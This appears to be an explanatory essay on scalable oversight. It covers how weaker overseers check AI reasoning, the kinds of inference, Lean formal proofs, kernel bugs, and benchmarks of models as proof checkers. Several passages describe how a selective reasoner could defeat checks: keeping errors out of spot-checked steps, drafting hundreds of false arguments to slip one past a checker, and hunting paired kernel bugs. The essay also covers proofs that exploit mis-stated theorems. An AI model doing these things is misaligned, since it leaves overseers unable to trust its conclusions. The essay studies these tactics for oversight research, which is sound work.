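# Which Kinds of Machine Reasoning a Weaker Overseer Can Check

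## What it means to check reasoning, and the six kinds of inference

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. The overseer is the person or AI model that decides whether to accept another system's conclusion. "Weaker" means only less able at the task in question. A water engineer, for example, may know less than an AI system about pump vibration but far more about the town the pump serves. An overseer who can work out the conclusion alone can compare the two results, but otherwise the overseer needs some other basis for accepting or rejecting the system's conclusion.

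Such cases are no longer unusual. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that in 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, solved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. Hardly anyone who will rely on that theorem could have found the proof. Likewise, when an AI system tells an operator that a pump is about to break, the operator could rarely have worked that out alone.

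### The answer, the argument and the record

Checking the answer means testing the conclusion directly, whatever reasoning led to it. Checking the argument means testing whether the stated reasons support the conclusion. Checking the record means trusting a conclusion because its source has been right on similar questions with known answers.

Suppose the AI system reports that a pump's shaft is out of line with its motor. The operator can check the answer by measuring the coupling with a gauge, the argument by reading how the system justifies the diagnosis from the vibration data, or the record by looking up how many of the system's last hundred diagnoses the mechanics confirmed. Any one of these can be bad even when the other two are good. A good argument based on a faulty sensor can lead to a false diagnosis, and a good record on small pumps may be weak evidence about a large one.

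A check is sound if false claims fail it, and complete if true claims can pass it, though a true claim may need the right supporting material to pass. A certificate is supporting material supplied with an answer to make the answer easy to check.

Factoring shows how little computation it can take to check an answer that was hard to find. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number, the product of two secret primes, published as a challenge to codebreakers. Weis (2026) reports in *RSA-896* that he factored it with Claude on 19 September 2026. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to some 1,100 GPUs running in parallel. Weis printed both primes, each 135 digits long. Multiplying them by the school method takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop can do easily. A reader with a pocket calculator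 can do a partial check by multiplying the last six digits of each prime. The result is 557919 × 513489 = 286,485,269,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 269391.

The two primes are a certificate that RSA-896 is not prime. Multiplying them is a sound check, since no wrong pair gives the right number, and a complete one, since every composite number has a pair that does. Newsroom America reports that Weis found the primes with coordinated computing capacity and no new algorithm, but the check does not depend on how he found them.

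We should not expect this everywhere. Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard. *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (America 2.0, 2026) reports only that no laboratory had published a fast method as of 28 November 2026. It was also still unknown at that date whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions has a quick way of finding them, which is the P versus NP question. Factoring is also unusually easy to check. *Cryptopocalypse* (Recht, 2026) counts it among the "edge-case" problems that lie in both NP and coNP, which means that both "yes" and "no" answers have short certificates. When the question is whether a number has a prime factor below some limit, such a factor proves a "yes" and the complete list of prime factors proves a "no".

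For many planning problems, it seems easy to check that a proposed solution works but hard to check that none exists. If an AI system proposes a pumping schedule that keeps the electricity bill under a certain amount, the operator can check it by adding up the costs. If the system reports that no such schedule exists, nobody knows of a short certificate that would prove this in general.

Sometimes nobody can check the answer directly. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses an AI-discovered quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems, the mathematical basis of some newer encryption. Nobody can test the algorithm by running it at full scale, because no existing quantum computer is large enough, and it would apparently be impractical even on one that was. Aaronson, an expert on quantum computing, wrote that he would assume the result was correct and continued on that assumption.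 Outsiders could do little else that day, because the paper with the argument was not yet out.

Predictions have a milder form of this problem. The operator can test "this pump will fail within three months" by waiting, but a sensible operator replaces the bearing and so never learns whether the prediction was right.

### Honest error and selection

How useful a check is depends on where the mistakes come from. An honest reasoner's mistakes don't depend on what the overseer will look at, but a selective reasoner chooses what the overseer sees. It can do this without saying anything false, for instance by passing on only three alarming vibration readings out of forty.

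If ten steps in a 200-step maintenance report are wrong, an operator who checks 20 steps at random will miss all ten errors about one time in three. Checking 60 brings that below 3 percent, so spot checks work well enough on unintentional errors. But if the reasoner knows in advance which steps the operator will check, it can keep its errors out of those steps, and the operator will always miss all of them.

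Selection among whole arguments is worse. Suppose a check wrongly passes 1 percent of false arguments. An honest reasoner that submits a single false argument gets it past the check 1 percent of the time, but a reasoner that privately drafts 300 independent arguments for the same false claim, and submits whichever would pass, succeeds about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Against a selective reasoner, a low average error rate is not enough, because the check has to reject even the best false argument that anyone can find. The pocket-calculator test above would catch a miscopied digit among the last six of either prime, but it ignores the other 129, so anyone can write down two long numbers that pass it without being the right factors. Ruling those out requires the full multiplication.

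An AI system can mislead its overseer without intending to. Training that rewards the system whenever its overseer approves will favour whatever wins approval, including errors the overseer cannot see. One proposed remedy is debate, in which a second AI system has an incentive to point out what the first left out.

### The price of a check

The online essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that many conclusions are uncheckable only because checking them would take more resources than the overseer has. Its central case is an AI system that takes a great many actions. A person could understand any one of them after long enough study, but studying them all would take far too many resources. Each action therefore gets a limited amount of oversight, which determines how subtle a flaw must be to go undetected.

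If a utility's AI system sends out 60 recommendations a day and one engineer has six hours to review them, the engineer has six minutes for each. That is enough time to compare a pump's rating with the required pressure, but not to take the pump apart. The engineer will miss a flaw that takes an hour to find, even if they would fully understand it.

The essay also distinguishes between having too few checks and getting them too late. Waiting three months to see whether a pump fails takes almost no labour, but it doesn't help someone who must decide today. In the discussion below the essay, its author adds that the overseer need not know the best answer to a problem, only how good the offered answer is. This is a looser version of the point about factoring.

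The argument depends on a forecast that the first really dangerous systems will not be very much smarter than people, so that spending a whole project's budget on examining a single action would expose what was wrong with it. The essay concedes that for arbitrarily subtle actions, "too expensive" and "impossible" mean the same thing. The forecast looks less secure after a year in which an AI model helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Still, people can work through a proof given time, and programs that check formal proofs greatly reduce the effort. Whether reasoning is checkable always depends on how much time and money is available, and the amount needed varies a great deal with the kind of reasoning.

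### Six kinds of inference at one pump

The operator of a town's water supply gets advice about one pump from a stronger AI system. The advice can take six forms.

| Kind | What the AI system tells the operator | How it can be false though every stated reason is true |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The pump cannot reach the 7 bar that the upper town requires, because it delivers 6 bar at most | It cannot |
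| Induction | Pumps with this vibration pattern usually fail soon, so this one probably will | This pump is an exception |
| Abduction | A misaligned shaft best explains the vibration | Something else causes the vibration |
| Analogy | The same model cracked at another plant, so this one may crack too | The other pump cracked for a reason that is absent here |
| Heuristic reasoning | Treating customers as independent, no more than about 565 taps will be open at the peak | Customers open their taps together |
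| Intuition | A neural network scores the pump as "about to fail" | It comes with no stated reasons |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) defines a deduction as an inference in which the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. The operator may doubt the figure on the rating plate, but anyone who accepts both figures has no reason to doubt the conclusion.

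Induction and abduction are ampliative, meaning that their conclusions go beyond what the premises contain, and a new premise can undo them. If the operator learns that someone loosened the foundation bolts last week, the diagnosis of misalignment may no longer hold. But no new fact could make the pump deliver 7 bar while both original premises remain true. So a reasoner that reports only truths but omits some of them cannot lead the operator to a false conclusion by valid deduction, though it can easily do so by induction, abduction or analogy.

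The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes inductive inferences as those that rest purely on statistical data. For example, this pump will probably fail within three months because 43 of the 50 logged pumps with the same vibration pattern did. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines induction more narrowly, as a step from particular observations to a general conclusion. The pump example needs that step, from the 50 logged pumps to pumps in general, and a second step from pumps in general to this one.

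Abduction infers the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. Here the operator has to judge whether misalignment, a worn bearing, loose bolts or vapour bubbles at the intake best explains the vibration. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) defines analogy as using known similarities between two situations to infer an unknown property of one of them. The operator may have only one earlier case to compare with, and so no frequency to look up.

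Heuristic reasoning uses a simplifying rule that usually gives a good enough result but is not guaranteed to. Suppose 10,000 households each have a 5 percent chance of running a tap at a given moment in the busy hour. If we assume they act independently, the expected number of open taps is 500, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 22. A count above 565, three standard deviations above the mean, would be rare. The independence assumption fails at half-time in a televised cup final, when many households fill their kettles at once.

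Finally, intuition is a judgment given without reasons that anyone could inspect. The network, trained on years of sensor data, outputs only a score of 0.93.

This list mixes two classifications. The first four kinds differ in how the premises support the conclusion, while heuristics and intuition are distinguished largely by how the reasoner reached it. One piece of advice can therefore belong under two headings. The tap estimate is a valid deduction from the premise that customers are independent, but the problem is in that premise. The network's score becomes evidence for an induction when the operator counts how many earlier scores above 0.9 preceded a failure. Checking a source's record is always an induction of this sort about the source.

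Published lists tend to keep to the first classification. Liu and colleagues recognise deduction, induction, abduction and analogy as the types of logical reasoning. They set aside "general heuristic approaches", by which they mean techniques such as having a model write out intermediate steps. Burnell and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, list the same four types plus mathematical reasoning, and remark that automatic pattern matching does not normally count as reasoning. This is slightly odd in a taxonomy that otherwise considers only what a system can do and not how it does it. An overseer cannot exclude pattern matching, because the overseer receives scores whether or not reasoning produced them, and some come with a written argument that may or may not have produced the score.

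### Where the borders blur

The list's core division into deduction, induction and abduction goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished them by how they arrange a rule, a case and a result. Suppose the rule is that misaligned pumps vibrate at twice their shaft speed, the case is that this pump has a misaligned shaft, and the result is that it vibrates at twice its shaft speed. Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result, induction from cases and results to the rule, and abduction from the rule and the result to the case.

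In his later work, Peirce meant something weaker by "abduction" than most philosophers now do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* quotes his schema: a surprising fact is observed, a hypothesis would make it a matter of course, and so there is reason to *suspect* that the hypothesis is true. Peirce placed this step in the forming of hypotheses, which deduction and induction then tested. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that the schema can't explain where a new hypothesis comes from, because the hypothesis already appears in the second premise. Modern writers use the word for justifying hypotheses, and the chapters below follow them. The difference matters to the operator, because a suspicion of misalignment is a reason to spend an hour checking with a gauge, whereas a finding is something the operator is expected to believe.

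Sudoku is a good test of how useful these labels are to a checker. Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2025) built *MME-Reasoning*, a benchmark of 1,188 picture-based questions, and labelled each one deductive, inductive or abductive. They classed Sudoku as abductive. They grant that a solver can in theory deduce the solution, but observe that people usually try a digit, see whether it works and go back if it fails. This describes the search fairly, but a solver who rules out a digit because it leads to a contradiction is using deduction, and in a puzzle with only one solution the clues entail every cell.

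The search for a sudoku solution hardly matters to the overseer, who can check the finished grid directly. A 6 × 6 grid, one of the sizes in the benchmark, has six rows, six columns and six boxes, and each must contain the digits 1 to 6 once, in agreement with the printed clues. Yuan and colleagues grade such puzzles this way, using a language model to copy out the solution and a script to test it against the rules. All of the roughly 118 questions they grade by script are labelled abductive. Circuit fault analysis has the same label, but a real technician would have no rule to run and would have to open the circuit. Sudoku and fault-finding are therefore very different to check, even though they may feel alike to the solver.

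Philosophers disagree about whether induction is separate from abduction. Gilbert Harman held in 1965 that induction is a special type of abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how the two can be hard to distinguish with the example of someone who has seen many grey elephants and no others, and infers that all elephants are grey because that would best explain the sightings. It classifies an inference as inductive if the reasoner appeals only to frequencies, and as abductive if the reasoner appeals to explanatory considerations, perhaps along with frequencies.

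On Harman's view, 43 failures among 50 vibrating pumps are evidence about the fifty-first if a real link between vibration and failure is the best explanation of the count. But perhaps the mechanics recorded vibration readings only for pumps they had already come to repair. Then the warning about the fifty-first pump would have very little support, even though the count and the 86 percent were accurate. Recounting the 43 failures checks only the arithmetic, so the operator also has to find out how the fifty pumps got into the log.

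## Formal proofs checked by a program

A program can check each step of a deduction, and a deduction doesn't raise questions like how the fifty pumps got into the log. A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language that leaves nothing for the reader to fill in. Lean, the proof assistant used for all the results below, passes every proof to a small program called the kernel, which accepts or rejects each inference.

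### A five-line proof

Here is a complete Lean proof, adapted from an example in the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*.

```
theorem swap (P V : Prop) : P ∧ V → V ∧ P := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

P and V stand for any two statements, such as "the pump is running" and "the valve is open", and ∧ means "and". The first line names the theorem and states that if P ∧ V holds, then V ∧ P holds too. The other four lines prove it. The second line assumes P ∧ V and names this assumption h, which leaves V ∧ P to prove. The third splits that goal into two smaller ones, V and P. The fourth proves V, which is the right half of h, and the fifth proves P, which is the left half. If we swapped the last two lines, Lean would report an error, because the first goal is V and the left half of h proves P.

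These commands are only instructions for building a proof. Lean turns them into a single expression called a proof term. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains that the kernel certifies this term. Here the term is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of V and returns them in the opposite order. A user could also write the term by hand, or replace the last four lines with one command that searches for a proof. The kernel checks the result the same way in each case.

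So it doesn't matter who found the proof or how. An overseer who accepts the result trusts the kernel and the axioms, which are statements that Lean takes as true without proof. Very roughly, Lean's three standard axioms let a proof treat equivalent statements as equal, treat equivalent objects as one object, and pick an element from any nonempty collection.

The length of a proof doesn't affect reliability either, because the kernel checks every step, unlike an operator who makes spot checks. The kernel is also fast. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one recent kernel checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds.

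### Theorems checked in 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A prize announced in 1908 attracted 621 wrong proofs in its first year. Andrew Wiles presented his proof in June 1993. Several mathematicians checked it intensively, and after two months a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took Wiles a year to repair.

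Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* gives this history and announces the first complete computer-checked proof. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August 2026 according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, with only occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Excluding boilerplate, about 7 percent of the lines were left over from failed attempts. A human referee would find these leftovers very annoying, but they don't affect whether the proof is valid.

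On 26 October the company Axiom Math released an even longer proof, of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists every finite simple group. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof that the list is complete, which takes up roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and that the resulting proof has 43.1 million lines of Lean.

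The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing hypotheses, but Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more notable. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a key claim in a 1986 argument fails for a particular group, PSL₂(49), and Axiom worked with two specialists, Lyons and Solomon, to prove a new theorem that fills the gap. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) notes that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong. The flaw had been in print for forty years in a field whose readers were experts.

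Both of these projects checked theorems that people had already proved. In November, AI systems proved a new theorem and supplied a formal proof with it. The theorem, VP ≠ VNP, is a relative of the P versus NP question for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. If the top row is a and b and the bottom row is c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant is quick to compute even for large tables, but Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that the work in the best known method for the permanent keeps doubling as the table grows. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no fast method for the permanent exists that uses only addition and multiplication.

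Anthropic released Claude's proof on 23 November. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it consists of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours later. That proof took a different route and came with about 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

Checking proofs of this size can require a powerful computer. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who started a community effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, tried to compile Anthropic's version on his own computer and ran out of memory. He writes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena, that he refused to vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An overseer without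 such a machine has to rely on someone else to compile the proof.

### Extra axioms and faulty kernels

Lean lets users add axioms, including false ones. It also lets them write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and work on the rest first. Lean's editor may then show a check mark beside a theorem that depends on another whose proof is unfinished. To catch this, users can run a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. If the list includes anything beyond the three standard axioms, the proof establishes the theorem only if those additional axioms are true.

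Mintpath presents the public repository *p-neq-np-lean* as a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP, and the code declares two axioms of its own. Mintpath describes both as classical results with published proofs, but the kernel has confirmed only that P ≠ NP follows if both are true exactly as written. While Mintpath disclosed its added axioms, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a case where a reader could easily miss one. The security company built a tiny bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean's editor marked as correct. The proof exploited a bug outside the kernel, and the list of axioms showed a fourth entry beyond Lean's standard three.

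A bug in the kernel itself is worse, because the list of axioms can then show no sign of a problem. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because of a programming mistake. A week-old version of nanoda, a checker that a different programmer had written independently, also accepted it, because of an unrelated mistake. Lean's developers had a fix one hour after someone reported the kernel bug.

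Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, took this as evidence against relying on second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared using a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. De Moura replied, in effect, that the false proof had needed a separate bug in each of two programs. He also reported that a researcher at OpenAI, using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, had since found several more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

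This seems to answer Paulson's point, though the new cases came from a deliberate search for bugs. We still should not multiply the error rates of two checkers as if their failures were independent, because a selective reasoner can search for a pair of bugs that work together.

A better remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. Since October, Lean has shipped with four additional kernels, and one of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that nothing it accepts can lead to a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked this proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. A faulty compiler could still introduce errors into the program, so the developers also produced a version in a second programming language.

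Claude wrote con-leche under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that people used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### A true theorem about the wrong thing

None of these remedies helps if the theorem is not the one people wanted. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* points out that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement.

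A utility that wants to prove a water tank never runs dry might write the claim as `level - demand ≥ 0`, where both quantities are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). There are no negative natural numbers, so Lean defines 300 − 500 as 0, and the statement is true for every level and every demand. Lean's kernel accepts a one-line proof of it, even though the town can still run out of water. The intended claim is `demand ≤ level`, and proving that would require a premise about how much water the town uses.

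The same trick works on famous problems. *Comparator*, the manual of a tool for checking Lean proofs, describes a challenge in which the solver must fill in a statement X and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to X. Whoever set the challenge wants X to be "true" or "false", but a solver can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself.

Some mistakes in a formal statement get noticed because they make it impossible to prove. Buzzard's example on Xena is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't require the numbers to be positive. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are the dangerous ones, because a proof can succeed without exposing them.

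Properly reading Axiom's statement of the classification means reading around 5,600 lines of definitions, most of which are not in Mathlib. That is only about one line in 7,700 of the whole proof, but the reader has to know both Lean and group theory. Buzzard says that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. A mistake in the definition of one group would probably make the list of groups wrong, and it would then be impossible to prove.

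This is good evidence against honest error. It is weaker against a prover that chooses its definitions so that the proof goes through: if no group satisfied the definition of "simple", the classification would be true at once. (Nobody needs 43 million lines to prove that, so the length of Axiom's proof is some reassurance.)

Reading a formal statement can take technical knowledge, as it does for VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic's paper proves the result over every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations. In some of these systems, 1 + 1 = 0. Plus and minus are then the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. 新智元 notes that a proof has to use a different polynomial in those systems. A formal statement that the permanent is hard over every field would be false, and one that left out those systems would be weaker than the result in the paper's title.

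*Comparator* documents a tool that lets an overseer check a proof by reading only what they already trust. The overseer writes the theorem in their own file. The tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, so that malicious code can't interfere with the check, and confirms that it proves the same theorem, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. The Lean Language Reference recommends this whenever a proof might be malicious, and it includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.

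This worked very well for Fermat's Last Theorem because Mathlib already had a statement of the theorem that Anthropic could compare against. The Lean community's guidelines, *Did you prove it?*, explain that Mathlib's maintainers have checked such statements, but that a Lean expert has to confirm the translation of a theorem Mathlib does not state.

Sometimes a reader can spot a mismatch between a paper's claim and its formal theorem at a glance. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October, many of them with some Lean code. Of the 290 results with code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, so the machine check does not cover the conjecture. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who knew only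 that the paper came with checked code could easily assume so.

### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

OpenAI's Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists needed careful review. Physicists use this theory to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined the proof. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the proof's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one.

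Their statement of 25 November says that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first not quite the one announced, because it was a bit too weak to establish that the theory it constructs is Yang–Mills theory. When a theorem states that a theory with certain properties exists, some other theory may satisfy it if the list of properties is too short. The committee had to formulate stronger tests of its own, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

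So the construction was right, but the statement meant to certify it had needed repair. The committee members could discover this without finding the proof or following it line by line, but they had to know what makes a theory Yang–Mills theory, which very few people do. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction rests on, a failing that no kernel can detect.

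### Programs that meet the wrong specification

The same gap exists in formal software verification, which means proving that a program meets a specification for every possible input, while tests cover only the inputs that someone tries.

A lecture from MIT includes a Lean theorem about the one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random secret key. If the message is 1011 and the key is 0110, the cipher flips the second and third digits to give 1101, and flipping them again gives back 1011. The theorem is that decrypting an encrypted message always returns the original. It does not show that the cipher keeps messages secret, because a program that ignored the key and sent every message unchanged would meet the same specification.

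A second gap can exist between the real program and the version the proof is about. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy functions into Lean from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, and prove theorems about the copies. One function counts the numbers in a range. For the range from 0 up to but not including 10, in steps of 3, it computes 1 + (10 − 1 − 0)/3 = 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. Every proof about this function assumes that the step is not zero, so the code that calls it has to guarantee a nonzero step.

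The proofs also apply to the real function only if the copy is faithful. Andrews and Zhang compare each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before the agents prove anything, and a second agent reviews the work. These checks are good evidence that the copy is faithful, but they don't prove it. The effort led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

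Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, argue that when the hard part is finding the right specification, a kernel may "flawlessly prove an incorrect theorem". For example, a program that controls a town's water pump might come with a proof that the pressure in the mains never exceeds 7 bar. A program that never starts the pump would also meet this specification. Adding a minimum pressure of 4 bar rules that out. But a program that switches the pump on and off every few seconds might stay within both limits and still burn out the motor within a week. The proof would not prevent this unless someone who knows pumps had added a limit on the number of starts to the specification.

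## Informal arguments checked step by step

Most deductions that an overseer has to judge are in ordinary language, where no kernel decides. Suppose an AI system advises a hospital on a hill that its new boiler will not run on mains pressure:

1. The town's pump delivers water at 6 bar at most.
2. The hospital stands 30 metres above the pump.
3. Water loses about 1 bar of pressure for every 10 metres it climbs.
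4. So the water reaches the hospital at about 3 bar at most.
5. The boiler needs 4 bar, so it will not run on mains pressure.

Step-by-step checking means judging each line separately, given the lines before it. An overseer who could never have planned a long argument may still be able to check it this way if the reasoner writes out every step, states its premises and keeps each step small enough to judge alone. The hospital's engineer can look up the first two lines and the boiler's requirement, knows the third line from physics and can do the subtraction. But line 4 follows from the first three only if there is no booster pump on the way up the hill, a premise the reasoner never states.

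### Small error rates over 200 steps

Real arguments are often much longer, and small error rates compound over many steps. If each step of a 200-step argument has an independent 0.5 percent chance of being wrong, only about 37 percent (0.995²⁰⁰) of such arguments are free of error. Similarly, a checker with an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly objecting to each correct step will raise at least one false objection to about 87 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of flawless arguments of that length.

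Suppose this checker also catches 90 percent of wrong steps, and the overseer accepts only arguments that draw no objection. About 5 arguments in 100 pass, and about 90 percent of those are flawless, compared with 37 percent before the check. But the overseer also rejects most of the flawless arguments. It could instead investigate each objection, but about two out of three would turn out to be mistaken.

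A second checker can reduce false objections. If an objection counts only when both checkers raise it, the share of flawless arguments that draw one falls from 87 to 2 percent, while the share of wrong steps caught falls only from 90 to 81 percent. These figures assume that the two checkers make mistakes independently, but AI models used as checkers often make the same mistakes.

### How mathematicians check a written proof

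*How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) reports on eight research mathematicians who thought aloud as they judged short arguments in number theory. They read 225 statements that they could reasonably have questioned. They accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20 and could not settle 6. For the other 77 they had to find their own justification, and only 15 of these justifications were close to a proof. In 19 cases they accepted a general claim inductively, after trying examples. One mathematician had to judge whether 3ᵃ + 1 always leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 8 when a is even. He tried a = 2, got 10 and accepted the claim, which is true but can't be proved by one example.

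They also disagreed about how much an author may leave out. One student argued that n is a multiple of 3 because n² is a multiple of 3 and n² is n × n. This inference relies on 3 being prime. It fails with 4 in place of 3, since 2 × 2 is a multiple of 4 but 2 is not. All eight mathematicians saw how to fill the gap, but five ended up rejecting the argument, with reservations. According to Weber, they rejected it because they did not know which theorems students on that course could take for granted.

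Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they judged six arguments. Only the mathematicians reliably rejected the three that contained clear mistakes. The mathematicians split six to six on another argument, and two of them explained that it left definitions or assumptions unstated. They looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more than the students did, which suggests that they were working out the missing reason linking one line to the next. The students spent relatively more time on the formulae.

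Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found that mathematicians strongly agreed that typical proofs using standard methods were valid, but disagreed more about contested methods, such as drawing a conclusion from a picture. Mathematicians also don't always check proofs themselves. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, list three common ways of reading a proof, and one is to trust colleagues who have already read it, which amounts to checking the record.

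Weaker overseers do worse. Weber recounts an earlier experiment in which thirteen mathematics undergraduates judged a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two had a legitimate mathematical reason. Counting only the verdicts would therefore overstate the number of students who found the flaw by a factor of three.

### How well models check proofs

AI developers have used models to check individual reasoning steps for several years. As Saldivar and Slivinski recount, Lightman and colleagues showed in 2023 that feedback on each step trains a model to reason about mathematics better than feedback on the final answer alone. Many early tests of such checkers used fairly easy problems.

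Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 80 recent olympiad problems and kept 200 solutions written by three leading models of the time. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. The team then tested 29 models as checkers. The main score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a checker that passes everything scores 0.

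GPT-5 did best, scoring 86 out of 100 at judging single steps. It scored 70 when it had to name the first wrong step in a solution, and 76 when it labelled every step and the team took the first one it marked wrong. Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5 at naming the first wrong step, although it had scored 58 on an older benchmark. The weakest checkers marked nearly every step as correct.

All three models that wrote the solutions were better at labelling their own steps than at getting them right, which gives Pandit and colleagues some hope for weaker checkers. But this only means that the models did better than a checker that marks every step as correct, since such a checker would agree with the experts on exactly the steps the solver got right and so score the same as the solver. It is also discouraging that Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, failed to find the errors in the stronger models'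 solutions.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models as checkers of 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Experts had marked the fatal error in each flawed proof, so the team could also see whether a model rejected it for the right reason.

| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
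|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 79% | 73% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 35% |

Like some of the undergraduates, the models often rejected a flawed proof without finding what was wrong with it. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as an error.

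These results probably understate how well models check ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which a screening model had given inconsistent verdicts. *LemmaBench* (2026), which tests models on lemmas from new research papers, supports a more optimistic view. Mathematicians who reviewed its model judges found that they reliably judged whether a proof was valid. AI companies have also released stronger models since these tests.

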